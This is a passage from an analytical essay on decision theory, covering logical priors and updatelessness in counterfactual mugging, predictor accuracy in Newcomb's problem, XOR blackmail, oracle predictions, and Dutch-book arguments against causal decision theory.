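3. Suppose the agent must write a *P* that will face Omega with the millionth digit of pi as the coin. The agent can't work out the digit, but *P* can. The agent gets *P*'s winnings.
4. The only thing that matters about *P* is whether it pays when asked.
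5. In choosing *P*, the agent is therefore accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
6. An agent that gives each parity a probability of one half values this bet at $4,950, so it writes a *P* that pays.

*P* will pay even when the digit's parity is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. An agent that would refuse to pay after calculating the digit disagrees with the successor it would have written. The disagreement disappears if the agent never updates its original probabilities.

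An early objection was that *P* could work out the digit first and let the result determine its action. But Omega asks for the money only when the digit is even, so being asked already tells *P* the result, and *P* still has only one decision to make. The argument depends most on its opening step. A reader asked whether anyone had proved that step, and the reply was that no strategy is best in every possible world, since a world might punish agents for committing themselves. The other steps show what an agent that doesn't know the digit should write, but they don't show that an agent that knows the digit and never wrote anything has a reason to act as though it had.

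A logical prior must also let the agent use what it can calculate. Suppose somebody offers the agent an even-money bet of $100 on a digit of pi and lets it choose the side. Guessing wins nothing on average, but the agent can win $100 by calculating the digit first. The goal in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) is a theory under which the agent calculates the digit for this bet but still pays Omega.

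The workshop tried three constructions. The first built a theory one axiom at a time, checking only that the result had no short proof of a contradiction. This process could get stuck, because adding a statement and adding its negation might both produce a short contradiction. The second scored each theory by how many consistency tests it passed, and let a supposition imply whatever the best-scoring theory containing it implied. But then PA implied both that PA is consistent and that it isn't, because adding either statement to PA gives a consistent theory with a perfect score.

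The third construction seemed to work. It starts with several theories that may be inconsistent, such as PA with "the billionth digit of pi is even" and PA with "the billionth digit of pi is odd". It randomly samples valid proofs from each theory, with a probability that depends on their length, and uses them to estimate what would follow if the agent ran a given program. The agent then picks the best *program* instead of the best action. The best program calculates the digit before betting in the ordinary bet, and it pays in Omega's game if the theories are given suitable weights. But the construction needs those weights as an input, so it shows how an agent could use a logical prior but not which one to use.

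Later work had difficulty representing ignorance of the digit. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried to use probabilities that start out uncertain about which mathematical theory applies. These probabilities are higher for strings of digits that a short program can print. A short program can print pi, but a string that matches pi for a million digits and then departs from it needs a longer one. The prior therefore assigns a high probability to the true digit and almost no probability to the world in which Omega pays. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes how this problem made some researchers doubt that an agent could ever be fully updateless.

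Even a workable prior would build its programmers' ignorance into the agent. In Garrabrant's problem, an agent whose programmers knew Benford's law would pay, while one whose programmers had never heard of it and used equal weights would refuse, though both agents know that the digit is 2. A comment under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* raises the more general worry that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments because of *trapped priors*, early opinions that later learning can't correct.

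### Whether impossible worlds should count

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) gives an example in which such a prior leads to a much larger loss. An agent wants only to make paperclips. Omega has worked out that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and has therefore given the agent control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, the universe could have produced either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and Omega would have given control to an agent that wants only staples. The staple-maker now asks for control, arguing that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap, because a half chance of 10²⁰ is much better than a half chance of 10¹⁰.

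If the paperclip-maker agrees, it gets no paperclips. Wei Dai asks how far the principle goes, since an agent could also ask what deal it would have made if it hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2.

One participant argued that the agent should keep control, because learning a mathematical fact differs from seeing how a coin landed. An agent that sees the coin learns which possible world it is in, and the other worlds keep their value. Working out the digit shows the agent that the even world is not among the possible ones, so that world has no value. Both agents know the digit, so they can use it to decide what deal would be fair, and the staple-maker has nothing to offer.

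The same participant then noticed that knowing the digit would remove any chance of the larger prize, whatever the digit was. An agent seems to be doing something wrong if it can expect to lose by learning a fact, no matter what the fact turns out to be. After changing sides more than once, the participant admitted to not knowing how to decide in such problems.

Others defended paying on the grounds that about half of all logical coins land each way. Suppose an agent actually meets two Omegas, one using the 10,000th digit of pi and the other the 10,001st. If it pays when asked and the second Omega predicts this correctly, it loses $100 in the first game and gains $10,000 in the second. It ends up $9,900 richer without giving any weight to an impossible world. An agent that expects many such games therefore has a good reason to pay, but this isn't the reason Omega offers, and it doesn't apply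 if there is only one game.

When there is only one game, changing how the agent interprets "if" doesn't make it pay. The functional agent in *Operationalizing FDT* refuses, as evidential and causal agents do, unless it separately commits to acting on its earlier uncertainty about mathematics. *Operationalizing FDT* concedes that needing this commitment may make its version of FDT less appealing than one that could work without such commitments.

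## Whether a predictor's accuracy covers the options not taken

The games in the last two sections assume that Omega predicts correctly. Saying that Omega is never wrong may mean that its forecast matches what the agent actually does (*actual accuracy*), or that the forecast would match the agent's choice whatever the agent chose (*counterfactual accuracy*). The difference matters to an agent that is still deciding, because it will take only one of its options and has to imagine the others.

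### What counterfactual accuracy assumes

In Newcomb's problem, counterfactual accuracy amounts to two conditionals:

- If the agent took one box, the predictor would have forecast one-boxing.
- If the agent took both boxes, the predictor would have forecast two-boxing.

Given the rule for filling the opaque box, it follows that the agent would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. If the agent is certain of these conditionals, even the causal formula that uses □→ scores one-boxing at 1,000,000 and two-boxing at 1,000. The agent favors one-boxing without changing its theory because the description of the predictor already included the counterfactual that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

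A predictor's accuracy about the option actually taken does not make one-boxing better under the causal formula. Suppose the agent is certain that the forecast is right and thinks it equally likely to take one box or both. The agent then gives the opaque box a 50% chance of being full, and two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more than one-boxing under the causal formula.

A long record of correct forecasts is evidence that a predictor is accurate about the choices people actually make. It can't show directly that a forecast would have been different if someone had chosen differently, because each person in the record made only one choice. To infer counterfactual accuracy from the record, the agent needs a view about how the predictor works. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow uses "foreknowledge" to mean knowledge that is caused by the future event it is about. If Newcomb's predictor had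 foreknowledge in this sense, the choice would cause the forecast, and a causal agent should take one box. The usual predictor relies on earlier evidence, so a causal agent doesn't have this reason to take one box.

*Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) argues that the correct payoff table for Newcomb's problem supports taking one box, and that this also vindicates the view that God's knowledge depends counterfactually on what will happen. One-boxing and counterfactual accuracy support each other in the paper, so a two-boxer will want a separate argument for one of them.

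### Taking both boxes against a perfect predictor

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, defended two-boxing even against a predictor they called infallible. As *Two-boxing is irrational* explains, they meant a predictor that in fact always predicts correctly. Before choosing, an agent can consider two conditionals, "if I took one box, I would get a million" and "if I took both, I would get just a thousand". On their account, the conditional about the option the agent won't take is false. If the agent is going to take both boxes, the opaque box is empty, and the agent would get nothing by taking only that one. If the agent is going to take one, the opaque box is full, and the agent would get $1,001,000 by taking both. The predictor's record stays perfect because it would be wrong only if the agent took the other option, which the agent doesn't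 do.

This defence depends on excluding backtracking. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that ordinary English always excludes it, but lets Gibbard and Harper stipulate that their conditionals do. It argues instead that a committed two-boxer can only be aiming to get more than he *would* get by taking one box. He can't be aiming to get the most money, since he expects $1,000 and believes he will get a million if he takes one box. Nor can he be aiming to get more than nothing, because he could achieve that with one box too.

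The paper argues that an aim stated with "would" justifies an action only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it produces an aim that we can state without "would". In its example, a businessman wants to do better than his rival would do in his place. He believes the rival would make $1 million, so he has the plain aim of making more than $1 million. This gives him a reason to reject an easy deal worth $900,000 and pursue a harder one worth $2 million. The two-boxer believes he would get nothing by taking one box, so his plain aim is to get more than nothing, which doesn't favour two-boxing.

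A causalist can reject this principle. Both of the businessman's aims favor the same deal, as they do in most ordinary choices, so his case can't show which aim should guide us when they conflict. But a two-boxer must still accept, as the argument shows, that his reason for acting is a comparison with something he is sure won't happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to the comparison itself. A causal agent that leaves with $1,000 will say that it would have left with nothing if it had taken one box. It is imagining that a predictor it knows to be perfect made a mistake on this occasion. The agent chooses as if such a mistake could happen, even though it doesn't believe that one does.

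They argue that this can be very costly, using a version of Death in Damascus. Death predicts the agent perfectly, survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. For $1, the agent can buy a coin whose result Death can't foresee. If the agent is confident to degree *p* that it will stay, the causal values are

$$EU(\text{stay}) = 1{,}000{,}000(1-p) \qquad EU(\text{flee}) = 1{,}000{,}000p - 1{,}000$$

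Whatever *p* is, at least one of these is $499,500 or more. Tossing the coin is worth $499,499, which is $500,000 for an even chance of survival, minus $1 for the coin and an average of $500 for travel. The causal agent therefore declines the coin and dies, although it knows that Death will find it in whichever city it chooses without the coin. A causalist can't blame this result on a predictor that rewards irrationality, since Death treats everyone alike and anyone can buy the coin.

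Fischer (2001), in *Critical Notice*, tries to settle the matter without deciding whether to allow backtracking. Lewis excluded it from Newcomb's problem and Terence Horgan allowed it, and Fischer thinks neither could decisively refute the other. He argues from the principle that an agent can do only what would continue the actual past. If the million is in the box, every future open to the agent contains it, and the best is the one where the agent takes both boxes. If the box is empty, taking both is again best. So the agent should take both boxes when the predictor is *inerrant*, meaning it is never actually wrong but could be.

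Fischer gives the opposite advice when the predictor is *infallible*, which he defines as being wrong in no possible world, a stronger condition than counterfactual accuracy. The agent can only do what such a predictor has forecast, whether that is taking one box or both, so there is no second available option for two-boxing to beat. The agent doesn't know which option is open to it, but it knows that it is better off in the world where it takes one box, so Fischer recommends one-boxing.

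Jordan Howard Sobel found this strange for two reasons. First, someone who knows that one of two doors is sealed can wonder which one he will leave by, but he can't decide between them. Second, if the agent can do only one thing, that thing is the best available, so by Fischer's principle either choice should count as rational. Fischer replied that a person can *make* a choice without *having* one, by asking which option the reasons favour. This explains how deliberation could continue, but the person is then comparing two worlds, one of which is impossible. A deterministic agent faces the same difficulty when it supposes a different output. In *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, Carlson (1998) disputes Fischer's claim that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking conditionals and still use the dominance argument.

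*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* calls a predictor "infallible" if it is certain to be right about the option the agent actually takes. It argues that it is irrational to think this makes a difference, and that the temptation to think so is a cognitive illusion. The arithmetic supports this for both evidential and causal decision theory. Raising the accuracy from 99% to 100% increases the evidential value of one-boxing from $990,000 to $1,000,000, and two-boxing keeps its causal advantage of $1,000. Fischer's infallible predictor differs because it makes one of the options impossible.

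### An oracle that announces its forecast

Newcomb's predictor keeps its forecast to itself. An oracle announces its forecast to the agent, so the agent can react to it. Leong's *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds* discusses an example from Joe Carlsmith in which the agent must bet on a baseball game that the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
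|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +1 | −2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | +2 |

Betting on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average, and betting on the Red Sox is worth −0.7. But before the agent bets, an oracle tells it whether it will win its bet. If it will win, it would rather win 2 on the Red Sox than 1 on the Yankees, and if it will lose, it would rather lose 1 on the Red Sox than 2 on the Yankees. An evidential agent therefore bets on the Red Sox either way, and loses 90% of the time.

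Leong thinks the mistake is to apply the oracle's statement to both bets. Suppose the oracle knows that the Yankees will win and that the agent will bet on them if it hears "you will win". The oracle can then safely tell the agent this without needing to know how a bet on the Red Sox would have turned out. If the agent were disposed to switch to the Red Sox on hearing the statement, the oracle wouldn't have made it.

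What the oracle can truthfully say depends on how the agent would respond to each announcement:

| If told "you will win" / "you will lose", the agent bets on | Yankees are going to win | Red Sox are going to win |
|---|---|---|
| Yankees / Yankees | "You will win" | "You will lose" |
| Red Sox / Red Sox | "You will lose" | "You will win" |
| Yankees / Red Sox | either | neither |
| Red Sox / Yankees | neither | either |

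Leong points out the "neither" in the last row, where the oracle has to stay silent. Nesov suggested that if the oracle charged a fee of 100 for each prediction, the agent would benefit from becoming someone the oracle can't make a correct prediction about. An agent that follows the last row avoids the fee whenever the Yankees are going to win, which is 90% of the time.

If an agent knows that the oracle needs to be right only about the agent's real choice, it might try to prove the oracle wrong by choosing an option the statement doesn't cover. An agent that doesn't know which options the statement covers can't tell how to use it to compare them. Nesov would therefore have the agent stipulate that the statement is correct under every option. Someone in the discussion gave a similar example in which the oracle announces that the world will follow the laws of physics. The agent wants to imagine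 a lawful world under every option, even though taking any option other than its real choice would break those laws.

For many statements the stipulation is harmless. If an oracle says that a taxi will arrive in one minute, the agent should get its coat, because the taxi will come whether or not the agent does so. But in the baseball problem the stipulation leads to a worse bet. An agent that hears "you will win" and holds this true under both bets compares winning 1 on the Yankees with winning 2 on the Red Sox, and chooses the Red Sox. It does better if it holds fixed only that the oracle tells the truth, and lets the oracle's statement vary with the agent's policy. Always betting on the Yankees then scores 0.7, and always betting on the Red Sox scores −0.7. The oracle is right in both calculations, so its accuracy doesn't determine which one the agent should use.

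One commenter rejected Leong's whole approach, arguing that if a supposed oracle tells an agent it will win, and the agent bets on the Red Sox and loses, the oracle wasn't real. Whatever the agent decides, the commenter argued, a real oracle's statement will be correct for that decision. The commenter also thought that anyone who imagines taking one box and finding it empty is implicitly doubting that Omega is a perfect predictor. This is a fair point about what the agent should *expect*, and a causal theorist can agree with it. But it doesn't show that the same statement would have been true if the agent had decided otherwise.

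Leong claims that the baseball example damages both EDT and CDT because both apply the prediction to every option, but Gallow's version of CDT doesn't do this. In one of his examples, Santa has left a gift for you and one for your sister, and one contains a toy and the other coal. You have a sticker to put on either gift, and an oracle tells you that the gift you put it on contains the toy. An evidential agent puts the sticker on its own gift, since it is then certain of getting the toy. Gallow's causal agent sees no advantage in this, because the sticker can't move the toy. Suppose your gift contains the toy and you put the sticker on it. If you had put the sticker on your sister's gift instead, the gift with the sticker would have contained coal.

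The oracle has seen the future, so the agent's choice is one of the causes of what the oracle said. The agent therefore can't hold fixed everything that led up to its choice, since that would include the choice itself. Gallow admits that it is tempting to hold the oracle's words fixed, because they come before the choice and we usually hold the past fixed.

### Whether the wording decides

A problem's author could avoid some of this trouble by saying which options a statement covers. Leong's *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* argues that readers often settle this by convention. "Omega is a perfect predictor" sounds as if it holds whatever the agent chooses, while "You find out from an infallible source that Omega will predict your choice correctly" might apply only to the choice the agent actually makes. Similarly, "the first box always contains $1,000" seems to cover every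 option more clearly than the same sentence without "always". A phrase like "the game works as follows" has the same effect, because we expect a game's rules to stay the same whatever move we make.

These examples also made Leong doubt the erasure method described earlier, in which an agent forgets facts until each of its options is possible. If the problem's wording already shows which facts hold under every option, the agent may not need to erase anything. Otherwise, the difficulty may come from ambiguity in the problem.

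Leong raises the objection that counterfactuals help to determine which decisions are good, and which decisions are good is surely not a matter of convention. A commenter went further and argued that the paired statements mean the same thing, since there is only one world and what might have been exists only in people's minds. Leong largely shared this intuition but thought we can still construct a meaningful, though not unique, notion of counterfactuals. Leong has since written that these views have shifted.

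The conventional meaning of "perfect predictor" probably settles which problem an author has posed. One-boxing follows if readers take the phrase to mean counterfactual accuracy, but is still open to argument if they take it to mean actual accuracy. For an agent that meets Omega, though, no author has stipulated the problem, so counterfactual accuracy is a hypothesis about Omega, and how people use the phrase is no evidence for it.

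### A truthful letter about termites

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a problem called *XOR blackmail*, in which the wording is precise and the theories still disagree. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of two things is true. There is a rumour that the agent's house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what the agent would do on receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter only if exactly one of these holds:

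- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay.

The letter explains this rule, and the predictor makes no mistakes. The agent has received the letter. Should it pay?

An evidential agent that has the letter pays, because it is certain that there are no termites given that it pays, and that there are termites given that it refuses. It therefore expects to lose only $1,000 by paying, compared with $1,000,000 by refusing. The tickle defence doesn't help, because an agent that knows its own mind perfectly still reasons this way.

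But people who pay have just as many termites as people who don't. Suppose 1% of houses have termites, and the predictor deals with 1,000 owners who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse:

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 10 | 10 |
| Letters received | 990 | 10 |
| Total paid to the predictor | $990,000 | $0 |
| Average loss per owner | $10,990 | $10,000 |

An evidentialist could answer that, among owners who have a letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. This is true only because the predictor writes to payers whose houses are sound and to refusers whose houses are infested. An evidential agent that chose its policy before any letter arrived would compare the average losses in the table and refuse.

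A causal agent refuses to pay even after receiving the letter. If *r* is its probability that the house has termites, it expects to lose $1,000,000*r* + $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000*r* by refusing. A functional agent also refuses, but it considers what would happen if its procedure answered "pay" or "refuse" on seeing the letter, and lets whether the letter arrives depend on that answer. At a 1% risk of termites, its expected loss is $10,990 if it pays and $10,000 if it refuses.

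To see how these suppositions differ, imagine a house that does have termites, whose owner has the letter and is going to refuse. If we suppose that the owner pays instead, we can't also keep the termites, the letter and the truth of the letter, because the rule excludes that combination. Each theory gives up a different one:

| Supposing that the owner pays | Are there termites? | Does the letter arrive? | Is the letter true? |
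|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | No | Yes | Yes |
| CDT | Yes | Yes | No |
| FDT | Yes | No | There is no letter |

All three agents believe the letter's claim that exactly one of two things is true, but they can still disagree about what would change if they paid. To settle that, the predictor would have to add something like "if you paid, you would have no termites." On the causal and functional readings, that claim would be false for an owner with termites, so a predictor that shared either reading couldn't honestly make it to such an owner.

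### The same problem with a proof

In ordinary XOR blackmail, the predictor can decide not to send a letter, and we can at least imagine that it made a mistake. The logical version has no predictor. Early in life, before it has thought about choosing policies in advance, an agent proves that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money would not prevent its death, either physically or in the agent's diagram of which logical facts depend on which.

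An evidential agent burns the $10 because the theorem implies that, given that it burns the money, it won't die soon. But such an agent is no safer than one that would keep the money. An agent that always burns $10 on finding a proof like this can find a correct one only when it isn't about to die, while an agent that never burns the money can find a correct one only when it is about to die.

The causal way out of the original problem was to suppose that the letter was false. Here, an agent that isn't going to burn the money must suppose that a theorem is false, or that it never found the proof, to consider burning the money without also supposing its own survival. A functional agent's action depends, as we saw, on whether it cuts the arrows into its choice. The agent is certain of the same theorem either way, so accepting the theorem doesn't commit it to burning the money.

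## Whether an agent has reason to go along with the predictor

An agent can believe everything a predictor says and still calculate with its own counterfactual, but this may cost it money. If agents that do this reliably end up poorer than agents that use the predictor's counterfactual, then the predictor forces its counterfactual on them in a practical sense. We should also ask whether agents that go along with the predictor lose money.

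### A bet that causal agents lose

Causal agents do badly in Newcomb's problem, but they still leave with $1,000. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which a causal agent hands over money it could have kept. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. The seller has already predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. She and the buyer both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

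Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average. A buyer who pays $1 for it loses an average of 25 cents, so an evidential agent buys nothing.

A causal agent treats the contents as fixed. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be its probabilities, before it chooses, that the seller forecast no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money unless the seller forecast that the agent would buy it, and the same goes for the second, so

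$$P(\text{money in box 1}) + P(\text{money in box 2}) = (p_0 + p_2) + (p_0 + p_1) = 1 + p_0$$

This is at least 1, so at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain $3. The agent values that box at $1.50 or more, expects a profit of at least 50 cents, and buys it. After paying, it takes its own choice as evidence and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The causal agent would reason the same way if the seller ran the same forecasting program after the purchase, without looking at what the buyer had done. The purchase still wouldn't cause the program's answer, so the order of events isn't what misleads the agent.

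A functional agent buys nothing if the forecast depends on its decision procedure, as it would if the seller ran a simulation. If the seller instead relies on a statistical record that merely correlates with people's choices, a functional agent treats the contents as fixed, as it did with the statistician in Newcomb's problem, and can lose money in the same way as a causal agent.

The seller can still profit if she is right only 55% of the time, instead of 75%, by putting $2.10 in the box instead of $3. The causal agent values at least one box at $1.05 or more, while the seller pays out only 0.45 × $2.10, or about 95 cents, on average. Many people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

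One more offer makes the loss certain. On Monday, after the forecast is made, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The causal agent knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday it evaluates that purchase as it would anyone else's, so it expects to lose 25 cents and pays the 20 cents to avoid this. It could have refused both offers and lost nothing. A series of offers that an agent accepts one by one, although together they guarantee a loss, is called a *Dutch book*.

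### How causal theorists reply

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that this calculation uses the agent's beliefs from before it started deliberating. On the version of CDT he prefers, an agent should choose only what is best given its beliefs at the time of choice. As the agent leans towards the first box, it becomes more confident that the money is in the second, and vice versa. It can't settle on buying nothing either, because then both boxes probably contain $3. So it should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent gets a full box about half the time and makes 50 cents on average, which is more than the evidential agent, who makes nothing.

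If the seller *can* foresee how it will end, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is still intuitively better than buying a box, but he can understand the view that no option is then either permissible or forbidden. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a seller who watches the buyer and empties both boxes if the buyer tosses a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so an orthodox causal agent goes back to picking a box.

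They describe a repair that leaves the causal "if" unchanged. The agent uses several sets of probabilities instead of one, some on which the first box is probably empty and others on which the second is. It scores each option by the set that is worst for that option. Each box then looks like a bad buy, so the agent buys neither. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is $1,000 better on every set. An agent can therefore avoid the seller's trap without adopting anyone else's reading of "if".

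Ahmed's Psycho Insurance bet has a similar structure. Pressing a button wins $1 if a reliable predictor forecast that the agent wouldn't press it, and loses $1 if the predictor forecast that it would. Afterwards the agent may bet that the forecast was right, winning 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. An agent that presses and bets loses 50 cents either way. Suppose a causal agent starts out 70% confident that the predictor forecast pressing, and knows it will take the bet. Not pressing is worth 0.7 × (−1.50) + 0.3 × 0.50 = −$0.90, so it presses and accepts the sure loss of 50 cents.

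Schwarz replies in *A dutch book against CDT?* that the 70% shouldn't stay fixed as the agent deliberates. An agent that settles on not pressing becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this, and expects to win 50 cents. Deliberation could also come to rest at pressing, which is worth −$0.50, or at an even balance between the two, which is worth nothing. The agent avoids the loss if CDT tells it to pick the best of these resting points.

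Gallow describes a problem that is harder for causal theorists. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has forecast which box the agent will end up with. The predictor put nothing in that box, $100 in the next one, and a loss of $100 in the one before. Suppose the agent takes A. If the agent is going to swap, the predictor has probably foreseen that it will end up with B, so A holds the loss and B holds nothing. If the agent isn't going to swap, A probably holds nothing and B holds $100. Swapping gains the agent $100 before the fee in both cases, so a causal agent pays the $60 and ends up with an empty box. An evidential agent keeps its first box and breaks even.

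Schwarz accepts that the causal agent should swap and that it will probably lose $60. He blames the predictor, which put nothing in an evidential agent's first box and a loss of $100 in a causal agent's. But the causal agent pays the $60 whichever box it took, and by Schwarz's own account it would have done better to start with the box it swapped for.

### A bookmaker who forecasts nothing

Demski argues that a bookmaker can extract money from a causal agent if an action's causal and evidential values differ and the agent thinks it might take that action. The argument, which appears in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and in a more careful version from October 2020, doesn't need a predictor.

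An agent facing Newcomb's problem might be 50% confident that it will take one box and 50% confident that the opaque box is full. For this agent, one-boxing has an evidential value of $990,000 and a causal value of $500,000.

1. Before the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers it a side bet for $2. If the agent takes one box, the bet wins $500 if that box is full and loses $500 if it is empty. If the agent takes both boxes, the bet is void.
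2. The agent values the bet by its ordinary beliefs. There is a 50% chance that it will take one box, and in that case the box is 99% likely to be full. The bet is worth 0.5 × (0.99 × 500 − 0.01 × 500) = $245, so the agent buys it.
3. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for $1.
4. The agent now uses its causal formula. If it takes one box, the bet has an even chance of winning or losing $500, so it is worth nothing. If it takes both boxes, the bet is void. It therefore sells, and it has lost $1 whatever it does about the boxes.

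For any action *a* with evidential value *E*(*a*) and causal value *C*(*a*), the bookmaker sells the agent a bet that pays a small multiple of *U* − *C*(*a*) if the agent does *a*, where *U* is the utility the agent then receives. If *C*(*a*) is higher than *E*(*a*), the bet pays a small multiple of *C*(*a*) − *U* instead. The bookmaker knows nothing that the agent doesn't know, and the agent learns nothing between buying the bet and selling it.

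One objection to the Dutch book argument is that a causal agent is sure to take both boxes, so it gives one-boxing a probability of zero and won't pay $2 for a bet that depends on it. Demski grants this. For such an agent, the argument shows only that the evidential and causal expected utilities of the action it will take should be equal. They are equal in Newcomb's problem, because an agent sure to take both boxes gives the opaque box a 1% chance of being full, which makes taking both worth $11,000 under either theory. But CDT is supposed to advise agents that may not follow it, and Demski thinks it shouldn't advise an agent to accept a Dutch book when the agent is unsure what it will choose.

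Another critic asked where the agent's uncertainty comes from. If the agent would take one box only because of a random fault, the evidential value describes what happens when the fault occurs, which is no use to an agent choosing deliberately. The agent also shouldn't sell back its insurance against the fault, because the fault may occur whatever it intends. Another objection is that CDT is a rule for choosing actions, not for forming beliefs, so the agent should keep valuing the side bet by its ordinary beliefs while it chooses. Demski replies that selling the bet is part of the choice, so the causal formula applies to it too. This seems right about CDT as causal theorists usually state it, but a causal theorist could restrict the formula without taking one box.

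Demski concludes that a good theory of counterfactuals should usually agree with conditional probability, not that EDT is correct. *Dutch-Booking CDT* also questions how much weight Dutch books deserve, since evidential agents, too, make plans that they later want to abandon. If the argument works, it gives every agent a reason to use conditional probability, even an agent whose predictor interprets "would" causally or logically. That would support the evidential reading, but not the claim that predictors impose their own reading on agents.

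### Paying on both sides of the coin

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that refuses Omega after the coin has landed tails saves $100 and loses nothing. Chris Leong and another forum user independently devised a symmetric version, the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, in which refusing does lose the agent money. Omega tosses a coin and tells the agent the result. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays the agent $10,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would have paid after the other result.

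| Agent's policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

If we hold fixed what the agent would do if the coin landed the other way, refusing always saves it $100. The case has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, with the agent's response to the other result in place of the second prisoner's choice. Agents that always pay get $9,900 however the coin lands, and agents that never pay get nothing.

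Leong took this to show that an agent shouldn't consider only the possibilities that fit what it knows. A critic answered that the agent can benefit from paying even if it doesn't care about the world in which the coin landed the other way. The agent has no reason to respond differently to heads and tails, so its two responses almost certainly match. On the logical reading, paying brings it $10,000 in the actual world, just as cooperating does in the dilemma between copies. This argument doesn't give the agent a reason to pay in counterfactual mugging, where the $10,000 is available only if the coin lands heads.

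Leong accepted the criticism and suggested that Omega instead ask for $200 after tails and $100 after heads, so that the responses needn't match. But both sums are far smaller than $10,000, and an agent that would pay one would very probably pay the other.

*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a version with higher stakes. Omega tosses a coin, predicts what the agent would have done after the other result, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains the game and asks for $1. If it predicted that the agent would have refused, it does $1 million worth of damage to the agent. One reader said he would refuse, because the person who would be punished for his refusal exists only in a world that didn't come about. Another pointed out that he had just announced that he would refuse after either result, so Omega would predict this and do the damage in the actual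 world.

A different reader noticed that the new version replaces a bribe with extortion. An agent can benefit from being known to accept bribes, but being known to give in to threats can hurt it. The reply was to stipulate that nobody will ever find out and that Omega will never do anything similar again.

The refined version comes close to showing that an agent will lose heavily if it ignores a predictor's counterfactual. But a causal agent can understand Omega's "would" and still lose $1 million. It may know that it would have refused after the other result, and that this is written in the envelope. It keeps its $1 because paying can't change what is in the envelope. A functional agent pays because it treats the prediction as depending on its answer, and an evidential agent pays if it thinks that its two responses are correlated.

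### Acting on a commitment that nobody made

The main argument for paying in the original counterfactual mugging is that the agent would have committed to paying, given the chance. In a forum discussion, one defender of paying pointed out that when we ask in the abstract how to make decisions, we are partly choosing how we will decide later. It counts against a way of deciding if it makes us want a commitment now that we will want to break later. Someone who plans to go to a shop even if it is closed, then goes home on finding it closed, had a bad plan. Likewise, a causal or evidential agent that wants its future self to pay Omega, but knows it will refuse, seems to have a bad way of deciding.

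Leong agreed about future muggings. But the agent in the original problem hadn't heard of the game before the toss and hadn't committed itself to paying, so anyone who thinks it should act as though it had needs to explain why. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as though it had committed itself to taking one box finds a million dollars, and so learns that the predictor had been able to count on it to do so. But an agent that Omega asks for $100 can refuse, keep the money, and learn from its refusal that it had never been committed to paying.

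Leong also asked about a case with higher stakes, in which Omega wants to cut off the agent's hand because it would have saved the agent's life if the coin had landed the other way. The fact that the agent would have agreed to this in advance may then seem a weak reason to give up the hand.

The defender answered that every agent was built by somebody or learned from experience, so none faces a single decision without preparation, and that this preparation is a kind of thinking ahead. The defender said an agent might reasonably refuse a few muggings before it learns to pay, but shouldn't refuse forever. When Leong said that the problem concerned a single mugging, the defender granted that an agent with no chance to learn could reasonably do anything. In granting this, the defender gave up the claim that the agent must pay in the case Nesov described.

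The defender's argument still applies to most people who discuss the problem, because they haven't met Omega yet and can decide now to be people who pay. A causal theorist can accept this, since an early commitment would cause Omega to predict that they will pay, and so to give them $10,000 if the coin lands heads. The value of committing in advance is therefore no reason to give up the causal "if".

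Leong mentions a more cautious argument for paying, based on doubt about which view is right. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that it should value paying as it would have before the toss. Paying is then worth 0.02 × $4,950 − 0.98 × $100 = $1, so the agent should pay, though only by a small margin. This argument might help someone who actually meets Omega, but it can't show which view is correct.

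### Predictors that reward refusal

Committing in advance to pay Omega is worthwhile only if the agent is likely to meet a predictor like Omega. No-mega pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Someone might argue that for every Omega there could be a No-mega, so the two cancel out and the agent can ignore both.

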